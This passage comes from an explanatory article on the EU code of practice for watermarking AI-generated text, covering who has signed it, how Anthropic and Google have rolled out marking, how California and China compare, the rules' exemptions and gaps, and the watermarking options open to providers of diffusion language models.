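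None of the measures for providers depend on a model writing from left to right. A provider may add the watermark while the model is writing or afterward, and may use its own watermark or one from the model's developer or a specialist supplier. Bontcheva and colleagues also allow other techniques that perform at least as well as the ones they describe. dgMARK, which marks text through the order in which the model writes it, and TIDEmark, which can mark a finished block, would both fit these terms.

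### Who has signed

The code is a voluntary way to meet a legal duty under the Act. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that following the code is an adequate way to show compliance. According to the Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the code adds no obligations to those in the Act, and the AI Office will review it at least every two years.

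Signing the code does not guarantee compliance, but it changes how the authorities supervise a company. They will mainly check whether a signatory has followed the code, and may reduce a fine if it has carried out its commitments. Companies that don't sign have to show that their own measures are adequate. The Commission suggests that they compare these measures with the code point by point, and warns that they may receive more requests for information.

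The European Commission's (2026) list, updated on 18 November, has 103 signatories for the part on marking. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral, and the Commission also names Google. Inception, ByteDance and Ant Group, which was behind LLaDA2.0, have developed diffusion language models but are not on the list. Where the duty applies to them, they therefore have to justify their methods individually, but their absence doesn't mean that they break the law or that their text is unmarked.

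### What providers have put into use

Anthropic's rollout is the best documented. The company signed the code and promised that every Claude model launched in the EU from 2 August 2026 would mark its text from the first day, with older models to follow. It marks text worldwide using a version of SynthID-Text, which Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) describes as open source. The marks cover the chatbot, the developer interface and the programming tool Claude Code, though Anthropic says some platforms or features may not support every type of mark.

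In August, Anthropic also promised an interface through which users and others could test a text. IT Brief Australia reported at the time that the company had given no details of how it would work. Anthropic has since launched the private preview for approved organisations.

Anthropic marks source code and translations, although the European Commission exempts both. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that users can't turn the marking off. A single rule for all text is easier to apply than one that depends on what the user asked for, and it closes the gap that the translation exemption leaves.

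Google was using SynthID-Text in Gemini well before the law required it. *Google Is Not Going to Stop Ranking Your Claude-Assisted Content*, a response to rumours about search results by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, puts the gap at two years and says Google has never used the mark to rank pages. Anthropic says several other major providers are making the same change to comply with the Act. The Commission's list of signatories doesn't record which watermark each company uses or which products carry it.

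It is therefore less clear whether the commercial diffusion models mark their output than whether Claude does. Google signed the code and uses SynthID-Text in the Gemini chatbot, but Gemini Diffusion generates text differently, so neither fact establishes that its output is marked. Whether DiffusionGemma's output is marked depends on the software of whoever runs it. Neither the code nor its list of signatories establishes whether Mercury's output is marked. Each company could easily state which models it marks and how, which would help every business that builds on them.

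### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, doesn't require providers to mark text, whether it comes from a diffusion model or an autoregressive one. The law covers images, video and audio from systems with more than a million monthly users. Providers of those systems must embed hidden information about the content's origin, offer a free detection tool and let users add a visible label.

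China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, cover text. Services such as chatbots and writing assistants must add a visible notice at the beginning, end or another suitable place in the text. Files must also carry metadata that identifies the content as AI-generated and names the service. The rules encourage digital watermarks but don't require them.

China's mandatory labels don't depend on how a model chooses its words, so providers of diffusion models can comply as easily as any others. The labels are easy to lose, because a user can delete the notice and copying the text leaves the metadata behind. The EU's approach is harder to carry out, but its mark stays with the words when the text is copied.

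The Chinese and European rules also differ on recording who users are. A Chinese service may supply text without the visible label if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the service must then keep a record of the recipient for at least six months. The European Commission gives information about a text's creator as an example of data that companies should not process for marking. A watermark containing an account number would be hard to reconcile with that guidance.

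### Are the EU rules workable?

The rules prescribe little, which supporters can cite in their favour. The Commission calls the code practical and proportionate, and the large signatories evidently believe they can comply. The law firm Paul, Weiss describes the Commission's technical advice as very high level and notes that it endorses no single technique. This vagueness helps diffusion models, because a rule written around SynthID-Text or another watermark that uses a context hash would have favoured autoregressive models. During the drafting, industry also pressed for one layer of marking instead of several, and the final code requires only one for plain text.

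The law exempts corrections and translations from marking, which weakens the best-known complaint, that the marks will label human writing as artificial. Axios raised this complaint about press releases. It is fair for translations, but Anthropic chose to mark those, and the law does not require it.

A provider could draw this line more precisely with a diffusion model. When the model fills a gap, the software can distinguish the user's words from the model's, so the provider could mark long new passages and leave small corrections unmarked. The human words would still weaken the watermark signal when someone tests the whole document. Bontcheva and colleagues allow detectors to report which part of a text is artificial, but don't require it.

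A more serious criticism is that the rules leave gaps. Code, translations and texts under 200 tokens need no mark, and freely published models can reach the public without one. A 100-word scam message is exempt, although it is more typical of misuse than a long essay. The rules fit the Commission's stated aim of helping people recognise the origin of what they read, at least for long texts from well-known services, but they can do much less against people who deliberately hide that origin.

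### What a diffusion provider could do now

A provider's options depend mainly on whether it controls the sampling software and whether its model revises tokens after choosing them:

| Situation | Available mark | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Masked model, own sampler | Gloaguen and colleagues' scheme or DMark | Some loss of quality, weak against paraphrase |
| Model that can also write left to right | SynthID-Text in that mode | Slower writing |
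| Model that revises its text | TIDEmark on finished blocks | No test yet on DiffusionGemma |
| Rented model | The supplier's mark, or a rewrite by another model | Dependence on the supplier, or extra cost |

The first option is the most practical for a masked model. Both schemes use an ordinary green-list test, so the detector is simple to build and to explain to an authority. In Gloaguen and colleagues' scheme, a context of two preceding tokens protects better against false positives and forgery, but the provider should first measure how much accuracy its own model loses.

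The second option would slow DiffusionGemma down. In its left-to-right mode, a 500-token answer would take about 2.5 seconds instead of a third of a second, which is still faster than most people read. A service could use the fast mode for code and for text that only programs read, which need no mark, and the slower mode for long answers to people. It would lose part of the speed advantage where customers notice it, but having this option weakens any claim that marking is not feasible.

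Files are easier to mark because a PDF or Word document can carry signed metadata regardless of which model wrote the text, and the tools for this already exist. A long text in such a file also needs the watermark.

The provider would then have to document its tests. Most published experiments use a 1% false-positive rate and English prose, but under the code, results should cover the kinds of text the system produces. A useful test would cover several lengths from 200 tokens upwards, each language the service offers, and realistic paraphrases and translations. It would also use the number of passes that paying customers get, since many published results come from runs that finalized one token per pass.

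Finally, the provider needs an online detector, access for verified experts and a plan for the February interoperability deadline. A shared detector may be cheapest for a small company, because the code requires any group that shares one to admit other signatories, including small ones. A provider with a system on the EU market must already mark its output, whether or not it signs the code, because the last transition period ended on 2 December.
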